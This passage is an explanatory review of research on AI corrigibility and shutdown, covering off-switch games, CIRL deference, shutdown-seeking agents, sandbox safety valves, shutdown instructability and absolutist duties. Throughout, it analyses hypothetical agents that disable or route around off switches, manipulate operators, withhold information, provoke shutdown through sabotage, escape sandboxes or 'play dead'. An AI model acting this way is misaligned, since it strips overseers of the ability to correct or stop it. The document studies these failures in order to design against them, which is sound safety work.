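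This assumes that the robot's model of the human is right. Milli and colleagues describe the human's preferences as a weighted sum of features of each action, and they tested robots that had the wrong list of features. Robots with irrelevant features on their list obeyed more than they should have but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When the list omitted features that mattered to the human, robots obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than the blindly obedient one.

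"Should Robots be Obedient?" recommends giving a robot's model of human preferences too many features rather than too few. It also proposes that the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether the preferences it infers would have led it to do the same. If they often would not, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

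### An error the robot cannot doubt

The off-switch game is part of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot pursues a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a small programming mistake removes the robot's incentive to defer to the human.

In his example, a number θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. Since the robot does not know θ, it should pay attention to her orders. But in one system in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever she tells it about θ.

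In 5 per cent of all cases, θ is 1 and the faulty robot does this. The human loses 50 each time, which lowers the average value of the game by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders she gives.

Carey tries several repairs:

- **An ordinary shutdown button** on the risky path makes no difference, because the faulty robot ignores the order to shut down.
- **A hard-coded button** works. The human orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that takes the risky path anyway. Nine robots in ten earn her 1 and the other earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But if there is a way round the place where the button operates, the faulty robot takes it.
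- **A large reward for shutting down** makes the faulty robot stop, but the working robots stop too, so the average is 0.
- **A payment equal to the reward that shutdown costs the robot** succeeds if the way round the button is slightly costly and fails if it brings a slight gain. This is the weakness that the cable example exposed in utility indifference.

The robot is uncertain about the parameter θ but certain of the formula that contains it. Carey concludes that the theorems on deference apply only if the programmers made no errors in the robot's prior beliefs or reward function, and a shutdown button is meant for cases where they did. He would prefer a guarantee that requires only one small, verified piece of code to be correct.

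### What remains after the robot has learned

Even a robot with a correct model may stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn about *U* another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the information architecture as well as on calibration.

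Suppose the human errs one time in ten, so that deferring to her is worth 5. The robot could instead disable the switch and study records of her past choices. Studying them reduces the value by 0.5, but the robot would then misjudge the plan only one time in fifty. This option is worth 6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 5.3, so the robot disables the switch. Deferring is certain to be at least as good as disabling the switch only if the human never errs.

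The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. It describes an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is correct but believes that people know. If people approach the shutdown button while it is pursuing one of them, the AI concludes that this one is wrong and that people will do better by pursuing one of the others. Shutting down then looks like a good choice, but the AI can do better by avoiding shutdown, observing people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursuing that function more effectively than they could. If it expects to do this later, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it has learned anything. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* adds that a sufficiently advanced agent might take its programmers apart, molecule by molecule, to find out what they know.

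An AI that believes it cannot learn the correct utility function by watching people would not defer to them. It would defer only if it thought their choices depended on which function is correct, and in that case watching them would be informative. If their choices do not depend on this, the AI can probably find a compromise that scores better under all three functions than anything people would do. Either way, the AI eventually learns all it can. It then maximises a probability-weighted average of the functions it still considers possible. That average is itself a fixed utility function, so the AI has the same reason as any other maximiser to resist a change to it.

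The natural reply is that an AI that has learned what people really value no longer needs to defer. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can specify a starting point from which the evidence leads the AI to the right values. Arbital's article accepts that anyone who could do so would have largely solved the problem of aligning a superintelligent AI. A commenter on a LessWrong post, which argues that fully updated deference is not a strong argument against using uncertain utilities, wrote that many researchers expect attempts at specifying this starting point to fail and are interested in corrigibility because it might remove the need to get this step right.

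*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes the argument between MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Stuart Russell and others developed this approach. The post illustrates the fear with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it might welcome corrections about it, but no correction would change its goal of making paperclips.

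The objection is strong against using uncertainty to replace a working shutdown button, but weaker against using it as an extra safeguard while an agent is still learning and people are its best source of information.

Arbital's article suggests further research on agents that believe their own reasoning will reach the wrong answer, however carefully they try to correct for this. It compares their situation to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Such an agent might regard shutting down as its best remaining option, but nobody has yet turned the idea into a design.

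### What the human cannot see

The human in the original game knows at least as much about the plan as the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal chance, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions, again with equal chance, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

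| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, her best rule is to agree only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the pair can do. The assistant then bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same goal. When it does ask, she can infer that the code is for version 2.0.

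Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. But giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant asks about both kinds of code if she can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one kind without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3.

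Letting the assistant send messages to the human can also make it defer less often. In one construction, a single extra message changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. But if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies.

These models last for a single step and assume that asking the human has no downside. In them, an agent can share its user's goals exactly and still have a good reason to bypass her, so a designer who wants deference in every case has to give up some value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds by giving the assistant separate utilities for safety, including a penalty tied to whether an "off" from the human would really shut it down. It proves that these utilities are enough for corrigibility in an adapted version of the game.

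### Agents that might not value learning

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the theory of choice behind the game. He argues that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even if it did, it might not learn what people actually prefer.

The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that instead judged each option by its worst possible outcome would switch itself off if the human erred one time in ten, because deferring, although worth 5 on average, could end in −10. Even for an expected-utility maximiser, doubt about whether people's choices reveal their preferences works like a higher value of *e*.

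*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) offers some support for the premise that agents value learning. It extends the theorem from facts about the world to an agent's own values, and proves that under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has positive expected utility. But an agent could refine its values without leaving people in control of the off switch, for instance by disabling the switch and then studying people.

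### Helping and hindering by the same calculation

A robot that trusts the human will help with its own shutdown. Suppose the off switch is broken, so the plan goes ahead even if the human presses it. Waiting for her decision is then worth only 2, the same as acting, while with a working switch it would be worth 6 − 10*e*, where *e* is her chance of error. If she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, the robot would give up as much as 3 to have the switch repaired. It would also give up as much as 1 to cut her chance of error from 0.2 to 0.1, for example by explaining the plan more clearly. Neutral agents don't provide either kind of help.

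If she errs half the time, however, deferring is worth only 1, so the robot leaves a broken switch unrepaired or bypasses a working one. Its estimate of her judgement determines whether it helps or hinders her, and no range of estimates makes it neutral. Carey and Everitt have formalised *shutdown alignment*, a concept related to deference, as a property of the agent's policy rather than of its uncertainty.

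### Shutdown as the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers would put obstacles in the way. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe once the agent has completed certain tasks. As long as the agent could not break the code, it would do the tasks to reach the button. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down before using that skill for anything else.

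Goldstein and Robinson think that shutdown is much easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computer use below some threshold, or reward the agent in training each time it presses a button. They also argue that a shutdown goal is less likely to lead to extreme behaviour. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making more, whereas an agent that has shut down cannot take further precautions.

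Training could still produce the wrong goal. An agent that cares about the button being pressed rather than about shutdown would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. One that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from deleting it while it is off. And if an agent regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survived.

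### Safety valves

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives a more detailed version of the goal and compares it to a valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. The AI runs inside two nested *sandboxes*, which are closed computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a worrying ability can break out of it. A simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The AI's primary goal is to leave the inner sandbox and press the button, and its secondary goal is to be useful to people through a restricted interface such as text messages.

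For each dangerous ability, the designers give the AI a matching way to get shut down. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down when it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can shut the AI down when it solves puzzles about other people's beliefs and intentions that are easier than manipulating a real person.

Conitzer sees this as a way round a weakness of ordinary off switches, which protect people only if they can judge when an AI has become dangerous and are willing to give up its benefits. With a valve, the AI makes that decision by escaping, although the designers have to foresee the dangerous abilities in advance. He also sketches a proof that people who follow this method will never create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions:

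1. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there is a weaker combination that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People will finish testing an AI with abilities between the two before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will break out and press the button immediately.
4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four hold, some earlier AI would have pressed the button and ended development before the dangerous one existed. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong. The second fails if abilities jump suddenly. The third could fail if the AI has other instructions, because an AI that has learned to complete every objective it receives might postpone shutdown until it finishes its secondary task. The fourth fails if people respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, which he expects them to be tempted to do.

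### Provoking people into pressing the button

An agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach its button may still do harm to get people to press it, as Soares and colleagues feared. If it thinks that doing its tasks gives it a 60 per cent chance of being switched off and sabotage gives it a 95 per cent chance, it will choose sabotage. People usually respond to a dangerous machine by turning it off, but that would reward this agent. They could refuse to shut down an agent that misbehaves, but then they could not use the off switch when they most needed it.

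Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious. In a related discussion of agents that might try to disempower humanity before shutting down, they point out that starting a conflict is a less reliable route to shutdown than just trying to shut down, and that people who notice the attempt can shut the agent down themselves. This argument works when the agent gives warning before doing harm, but it is less reassuring if the agent's best way to convince people is to do the damage first.

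Conitzer answers that an AI able to manipulate people in dangerous ways could also persuade someone to visit the web page, which would be an easier way to get shut down. He admits that designers may sometimes misjudge which way is easier. Damage is a harder case than persuasion, because an agent with access to a company's files could delete them without understanding anyone's beliefs, and that might be enough to get it switched off. The intended ways to get shut down would have to be easier than causing any harm, however crude, that would make people switch the agent off.

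An AI that works well for years and then finds a way out could also endanger people who have come to depend on it, because it may stop when they need it most. Conitzer therefore recommends exits that an AI either finds straight away or never finds.

An agent that wants to be shut down would immediately repair a broken shutdown button and would never refuse a request to stop. But it would help people only to shut it down, not to judge whether they should. It would gain as much from falsely reporting faults in itself as from reporting them honestly, so people could not take its reports at face value. If they decided that it should keep running, it would treat their decision as an obstacle to shutdown.

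## Judging the agent by obedience, vigilance and caution

A shutdown-seeking agent would stop when told to, and a robot that trusts its user would repair her off switch, but each behaves well only because of what it wants or believes. Carey and Everitt instead judge an agent by its conduct and the effects of that conduct. Whatever the agent's goals, its policy is *shutdown instructable* if the agent stops when told to, the human tells it to stop when she should, and stopping does no harm.

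They judge the agent by its conduct because people can test conduct without seeing inside the agent or assuming that it maximises a utility function. But corrigibility in the original sense is partly about intentions. Soares and colleagues required that the agent not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers, and people cannot distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt by testing only conduct and its effects.

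### The shutdown problem as a causal model

Carey and Everitt use a *structural causal influence model*, which is a causal influence diagram with a formula for each event except the agent's decisions. Each formula determines the event from the things that affect it and some random noise. Once someone chooses a policy, it supplies the formulas for the decisions, and the model gives the probability of every outcome, with or without an intervention.

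A model counts as a shutdown problem if it contains a chain from early action *D₁* through request *H*, later action *D₂* and shutdown *S* to human utility *U*, whatever else it contains. The request is an event determined by a formula, which can represent any human behaviour, whereas the human in the off-switch game is either rational or errs in a specified pattern.

The model covers only one yes-or-no request. Carey and Everitt argue that this case is probably the key to the general one, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. A longer interaction can also be split into a series of such problems, one for each moment, where everything the agent did before that moment counts as its early action.

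They set the scale so that *U* = 0 is the level the human requires, and call a policy *beneficial* if E[U] ≥ 0.

### The three conditions

Obedience, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, protects the human only if she asks when she should. *Vigilance* is the condition that she does. Let pa^H be the information her request depends on, and let U_{S=0} be the utility that would result if someone forced a shutdown. She is vigilant if

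E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ H = 0.

The human is vigilant if she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, the run as it will actually go is worse for her on average than a shutdown. Both averages use the agent's real policy, including what it will do later, not her beliefs about that policy. She may ask more often than she needs to, so someone who always asks is vigilant even if she knows nothing. Better information about the agent's plans lets her be vigilant with fewer requests. A policy *ensures vigilance* if she is vigilant with probability 1.

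An agent could meet both conditions and still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it reorganises a city's power supply so that nobody else can run it. Letting it carry on is worth −10 to the residents, and switching it off is worth −100. They have no reason to ask, so they are vigilant, and the agent would stop if they did ask. *Caution* closes this loophole by requiring that

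E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

which the power agent fails by a wide margin. Caution is an average, however. If shutting down is worth 5 nine times in ten and −40 the other time, the average is 0.5 and the agent passes.

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form of shutdown instructability. It keeps vigilance and caution but replaces obedience with P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. This requires the agent to obey every shutdown request that is actually made, regardless of how it would respond to requests that are never made.

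### Four chatbots

Carey and Everitt assign numbers to their chatbot example. The user is equally likely to value the conversation (*L* = 1) or not (*L* = 0). The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate her. If it doesn't, her request matches her values, so *H* = *L*. Manipulation reverses the request, so *H* = 1 − *L*. The chatbot then stops or continues. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't, while stopping is worth 0 to both.

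The comparison is between a *respect-obey* policy, which leaves the user alone and does what she asks, and a *manipulate-invert* policy, which manipulates her and then does the opposite. The same equations also give results for a policy that manipulates her and obeys, and for one that leaves her alone but never stops.

| Policy | User who values the conversation | User who does not | Average utility | Obedient? | User vigilant? |
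|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | Does not ask; it carries on (1) | Asks; it stops (0) | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate-invert | Asks; it carries on (1) | Does not ask; it stops (0) | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate-obey | Asks; it stops (0) | Does not ask; it carries on (−1) | −0.5 | Yes | No |
| Respect-ignore | Does not ask; it carries on (1) | Asks; it carries on (−1) | 0 | No | Yes |

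All four chatbots are cautious, since stopping is always worth 0, but only respect-obey is shutdown instructable. The manipulate-obey chatbot does everything it is told and never touches an off switch, but it fails because its manipulation leads the wrong people to ask it to stop.

The manipulate-invert chatbot is unusual because it gives every user what she wants. Even its manipulated user counts as vigilant. She does not ask it to end a conversation she dislikes, but it ends the conversation anyway, so she is no worse off than after a shutdown and does not need to ask for one. The chatbot fails only on obedience, because it would be certain to carry on if someone set the request to "stop" by hand.

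### What a passing agent guarantees

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof sorts the situations in which the human may find herself into two groups. In the first, the run would turn out worse than a shutdown. A vigilant human asks in all of these, and an obedient agent stops, so she gets exactly what a shutdown would give her. In the second group, the run is at least as good as a shutdown by definition. Taking the groups together,

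E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

Suppose carrying on is worth 9, 3 or −15 with equal chance and stopping is worth 0. An agent that nobody can stop averages −1. If the agent is obedient and the human asks it to stop only in the bad case, the average is 4. If she is nervous and also asks in the middle case, the average is 3, and if she always asks, it is 0. The result therefore guarantees only that the agent does no worse on average than stopping, not that it will be useful.

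### Stopping when needed instead of when asked

Shutdown instructability requires someone to watch the agent all the time, which is sometimes impractical. The alternative is an agent that works out for itself when to stop. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if, for every pa^H that can occur,

E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ P(S = 0 | pa^H) = 1.

A run that is certain to end in shutdown cannot turn out worse than a shutdown, so the definition in effect requires that the agent never leave the human worse off, given what she can see, than stopping would. The definition does not mention the request. Respect-obey and manipulate-invert both satisfy it. In practice, such an agent would usually rely on preferences inferred from earlier interactions with people or from other data.

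Nearly the same proof shows that a cautious, shutdown aligned policy is also beneficial. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, because a vigilant human and an obedient agent together produce a shutdown whenever one is needed. A shutdown aligned policy is shutdown instructable only in the weak sense, and only if the agent does not shut down every time, its later action settles whether shutdown happens, it is cautious, and it remains uncertain about the human's values. Uncertainty here means that if the human might ask for a shutdown, or might fail to ask when she should, the agent can never rule out that she would be better off if it stopped, so it cannot safely overrule her.

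The manipulate-invert chatbot does not meet the uncertainty condition, because it can learn the user's values by reversing her request. It is in the position of the fully updated agent that Arbital describes.

The manipulate-invert chatbot's success depends on having learned correctly how manipulation affects users. Suppose manipulation has no effect on some users, so they ask for what they want. The chatbot still does the opposite, stopping for the users who value the conversation and continuing with those who don't, and earns an average of −0.5. Respect-obey still earns 0.5.

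### If the human changes her mind

Carey and Everitt take up Alexander Turner's suggested test of control, whether the agent would still obey if the human changed her mind. Turner calls an agent that passes this test *non-obstructive*, and suggests that non-obstruction is an underlying reason to want corrigible agents. Michael Dennis, commenting on Turner's proposal, conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

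The formal version considers a set of possible changes. Each one replaces the human's utility function and may also alter when she asks for a shutdown. A policy is non-obstructive if, after every change in the set, it still does at least as well as a shutdown:

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

A change *preserves vigilance* if the human remains vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes (Theorem 14).

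One direction reuses the proof of the benefit result. By assumption, the human stays vigilant after the change. The agent stays obedient because obedience concerns what happens when an intervention sets the request, which overrides whatever now leads the human to make it. The first inequality in the proof then holds as before.

To prove the other direction, we construct a human for whom the policy is worse than a shutdown. If the agent might ignore a shutdown request in some situation, suppose the human makes a request there and loses α whenever the agent ignores her. If the agent's work is otherwise worth 5 more than a shutdown and its chance of ignoring her is one in a thousand, any α above 5,000 makes the policy worse than a shutdown. If vigilance sometimes lapses, the same argument works with a human who loses α whenever the agent carries on in a situation where she should have asked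 for a shutdown.

Carey and Everitt use the theorem to defend how strict their conditions are. Even if an agent would disobey only in circumstances that never arise, some human it might have had to serve would not have control over it.

A shutdown aligned agent can fail this test. Suppose the chatbot's user now only wants to be obeyed, and gets 1 if the chatbot does as she asks and −1 if it does not. The manipulate-invert chatbot always does the opposite, so it is worth −1 to her. A chatbot that shut down whatever it was asked would be worth 0 on average, because half the users ask it to shut down. Obedience keeps its value when people's wishes turn out to differ from those the agent has inferred.

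The theorem has two limits. Non-obstruction does not include caution, so the indispensable power agent satisfies it. The theorem also covers only changes that preserve vigilance, so it protects people who change their minds and act accordingly, but excludes some of the changes that matter most. A user who enjoys the chatbot is vigilant without paying any attention, since she has no reason to stop it. If the conversations began to harm her and habit kept her from noticing, she would no longer be vigilant, and the theorem would not cover that change.

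### How silence can fail the test

Vigilance covers something the indifference designs leave out, which is whether the operator knows enough to ask for a shutdown when one is needed. Suppose an agent that runs a waterworks intends to drain a reservoir tonight, which would harm the town and give the run a value of −40. The operator doesn't know about the plan, so she has no reason to ask for a shutdown and is not vigilant. The agent therefore fails the vigilance condition, even though it has not lied to her or interfered with the button and would stop if asked. It would pass if it told her and she asked it to stop.

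Obedience has a similar effect on repairs. *H* is the human's request, so if a broken button keeps the request from reaching the agent, setting *H* = 0 no longer guarantees shutdown. This is true no matter who broke the button or whether the agent could have repaired it. On Carey and Everitt's reading, obedience therefore covers two of the original criteria for corrigibility: the request must actually lead to shutdown, and subagents must stop too.

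Unlike Thornley's neutral agent, which will not give up anything to change the chance of its own shutdown, a shutdown instructable agent must do whatever it takes to keep the human able to stop it and alert enough to do so. How much help this requires depends on the human. Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the agent and a particular human, so the same policy may satisfy the definition with an attentive operator and fail it with a tired one. The definition also allows the agent to cause a shutdown, because a human who asks for shutdown too often can still count as vigilant. An agent could prompt its operator to switch it off every morning and still satisfy the definition, provided it did no net harm in the process. Caution rules out provoking shutdown through sabotage, at least when the damage outweighs any good the agent has done.

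The duty to inform is narrower than it first appears, because vigilance depends on an average over what the human cannot see. Suppose the waterworks is worth 2 on a normal day, but one day in fifty a fault makes running it worth −40. If the operator cannot tell the days apart, running it is worth

0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 40 = 1.16

on average. She is vigilant if she lets it run every day, even though the agent knows which day is the bad one and keeps quiet. If it told her, she would stop it on that day and the average would rise to 1.96. Only when bad days become more common than about one in twenty-one does the average turn negative, and then she must either hear about them or ask for a shutdown every day.

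All three conditions can therefore hold even when the agent takes information away. Suppose the agent disconnects an alarm that sounds on bad days at the plant. The operator used to stop the plant one day in fifty, and now she never stops it. Given what she can now see, letting it run is still the better choice, so she remains vigilant, and the agent remains obedient and cautious. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. The formula supports a weaker claim, that the agent cannot use these methods to keep running when the human would do better on average, given what she sees, to stop it.

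Shutdown instructability does not rule out all manipulation, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge. A shutdown instructable agent may influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions on matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make up for it. In their example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. An agent might also manipulate someone into being vigilant.

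### What the other designs would need

The definition is useful for comparing designs based on quite different ideas. For each design, Carey and Everitt list assumptions under which it satisfies the definition. In the two indifference designs, the shutdown utility is a penalty of size *k* for failing to shut down, and the results hold if *k* is large enough.

| Design | Sufficient assumptions | Result |
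|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Any early action that is best for the task, given no request, leaves the human vigilant. After it, the agent can still shut down completely, subagents included. Every policy leaves some chance of a request and some chance of none. Shutting down is never harmful on average, whatever the policy | Weakly shutdown instructable |
| Causal indifference | The best policy leaves the human vigilant and is cautious. At least one obedient policy exists | Shutdown instructable |
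| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The agent learns the human's values exactly. It controls whether it shuts down. The human never asks for a needless shutdown. The agent knows everything she observed | Shutdown aligned |

Utility indifference requires that the agent be able to obey a shutdown request no matter what it did earlier. Under causal indifference, the agent prepares for such a request, so it is enough that some obedient course of action exists.

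A larger weakness of both indifference designs is that they assume vigilance. Designers must hope that an agent with no interest in influencing the request will leave the human's judgement intact. Nalisnick lists this among the limits of indifference in *The Off-Switch Problem*, a lecture at the University of Amsterdam, because the human must always inspect the agent's first decision. The assumption can fail, as with the causally indifferent agent that manipulates its operator for the sake of its task.

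Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has a different problem. The agent is shutdown aligned if it learns the human's values exactly, but getting from shutdown alignment to weak instructability requires it to remain uncertain about them. These assumptions are hard to satisfy together, and Carey and Everitt conclude that they hold only in restricted circumstances.

Since none of the three designs passes without strong assumptions, Carey and Everitt propose a fourth, *constrained optimisation*. The agent pursues its task but considers only policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If any such policy exists, the agent is shutdown instructable by definition. This guarantee is sound, but the whole difficulty now lies in the constraints.

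### Human values and certainty

Vigilance and caution are both defined using *U*, the human's true utility function. An agent would need to know *U* to check these constraints directly, and designers who knew *U* could simply build an agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves, and add that a corrigible system is supposed to help people even when its utility function is wrong, so a method that takes *U* as an input is not a satisfactory solution. Obedience does not depend on human values, so it comes closest to what Carey wanted, a constraint that a small piece of verified code could guarantee.

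Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate the other two conditions, vigilance and caution. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help to detect lies. Methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects could stand in for caution, since they do not require exact knowledge of what people value. The definition describes what such methods would have to achieve, but not how to achieve it.

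Obedience and vigilance both require a probability of 1, which no finite number of trials can establish. Three thousand independent trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, and leave open how close to certainty is close enough.

An approximate version of the benefit result follows from the paper's own proof. Let ε be the chance that the human is not vigilant or the agent ignores her, and suppose carrying on is never more than *K* worse than shutting down. The policy then falls short of a shutdown by at most ε*K*. If ε is 0.001 and *K* is 500, the shortfall is at most 0.5. Theorem 14 needs certainty because it allows for humans whose losses have no limit. Near-certainty is enough to keep the benefit result approximately true if the agent can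 do only moderate damage, but if it could cause a catastrophe, *K* may be so large that the bound is useless.

The model also contains only one human, and *U* measures how things go for her, so an agent that obeys its user and harms everyone else can be shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt accept that users may make harmful requests and that designers will sometimes have to limit a user's control. They suggest that control by a democratic process might be better, but concede that it can also produce inappropriate requests.

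### What counts as shutting down

The remaining gap is that obedience requires *S* = 0 after a request, but the model doesn't specify what shutting down involves. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple system. But switching off a system that runs an electricity network at once may be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents may change nothing. Soares and colleagues had already raised this problem with their example of a half-finished building. Carey and Everitt report that it has received little attention since, and suggest that an agent that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

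That ideal may conflict with itself, because returning control responsibly takes time and action, and both are forms of influence. Which agents pass also depends on how shutdown is defined. An agent that kept working after receiving the shutdown signal would count as shut down by Thornley's definition, but as disobedient by Carey and Everitt's.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, let the designer choose what counts as shutdown. They model shutdown as a set of *safe states*, which the agent cannot leave once it enters them. In a safe state, the agent may have switched itself off, handed control to people for the rest of the run, or taken some other irreversible step. Designers can also require, for example, that the agent stopped within five minutes of deployment or created no remote subagents, although Gunter and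 colleagues concede that it may be hard to measure whether an agent has created subagents.

They describe shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced than their own notion, which requires only that the agent eventually reach a safe state. Their notion drops obedience and vigilance, so an agent may resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it stops later. It can keep caution if designers count only harmless shutdowns as safe. It also adds a model of one way shutdown can go wrong, in which an agent "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave.

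An observer who saw only the agent's immediate behaviour could mistake an apparent stop for obedience. In Carey and Everitt's terms, whether *S* equals 0 depends on what the agent does after it appears to have stopped. Judging the agent by its behaviour was meant to spare people from looking inside it, but here that works only if they can keep watching the agent or if it cannot leave the safe states.

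## Rules against interference and a free option to refuse

Carey and Everitt's constrained agent must keep the human able to judge and stop it, a requirement that is hard to specify without knowing the human's values. A rule against particular acts is easier to state. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes an agent that may prefer to stay on but has duties not to interfere with the shutdown button and to comply when someone presses it. The idea comes from absolutist ethics, which holds that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing.

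### Duties in place of a price

Utility indifference requires the agent to expect as much utility from shutdown as from continuing. Barrington's agent does not need this balance, because its preference about the button does not decide whether it interferes. It compares acts by *expected deontic weight*, which measures how far an act is likely to uphold or breach the agent's duties. It uses expected value, which measures how good an act's results are likely to be, only to break ties.

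In the running example with *s* = 0, suppose interfering with the button has a weight of −1. Leave then has a weight of 0, while Prevent and Press have −1. The agent chooses Leave even though Prevent has the higher expected value, and it would still choose Leave if a windfall made the task worth a million. A finite penalty cannot guarantee that choice regardless of how much the task is worth. Holtman's car-making agent gave up its correction once the bribe was large enough to outweigh the penalty.

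Barrington argues that such rules are useful even to designers who reject absolutist ethics. Suppose they think there is a one in a million chance that disabling the button would be right, and a one in a hundred chance of a flaw that would make the agent want to disable it. If they learn that the agent wants to disable it, a flaw is about ten thousand times more likely than a good reason, so a rule that blocks the act will nearly always block a mistake.

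He also prefers giving an agent duties to giving it false beliefs. A capable learner may find evidence against a false belief that its designers gave it. If they make the belief too firm to shift, it will distort whatever the agent infers from it. An agent with duties can hold accurate beliefs about the button and about its own influence on people.

### How much risk a duty allows

A ban only on acts that are certain to disable the button would permit acts that are nearly certain to disable it. Since most acts carry some chance of disabling the button, a ban on any risk would rule out almost everything the agent could do. Barrington therefore has the agent round each expected deontic weight to the nearest multiple of a number *n*, which depends on the context. If *n* is 0.1, an act with a 3 per cent chance of disabling the button has an expected weight of −0.03, which rounds to 0, so the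 agent may do it if the results are good enough. A 6 per cent chance gives −0.06, which rounds to −0.1, so the duty forbids the act.

Small risks add up. If each of twenty acts has an independent 3 per cent chance of disabling the button, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk.

He expects that when two acts round to the same weight, the agent will usually still choose the safer one, because breaches of duty, such as killing, also tend to have bad results. But this reasoning fails for the shutdown button, because the agent prefers that nobody press it and so regards a disabled button as a good result. Suppose it can do a job in two equally quick ways, one of which has a 4 per cent chance of disabling the button, and both ways round to a weight of 0. If the agent values the outcome at 6 when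 the button still works and 10 when it is disabled, the safe way is worth 6 and the risky way is worth 0.96 × 6 + 0.04 × 10 = 6.16, so the agent chooses the risky way.

Rounding can also give the agent a reason not to check for risks. Suppose it can save time by drilling through a wall that has a 1 per cent chance of containing the button's wiring. The risk rounds to 0, so it drills. If it checked first and found the wiring, it would have a duty not to drill, so even a free check lowers its expected value.

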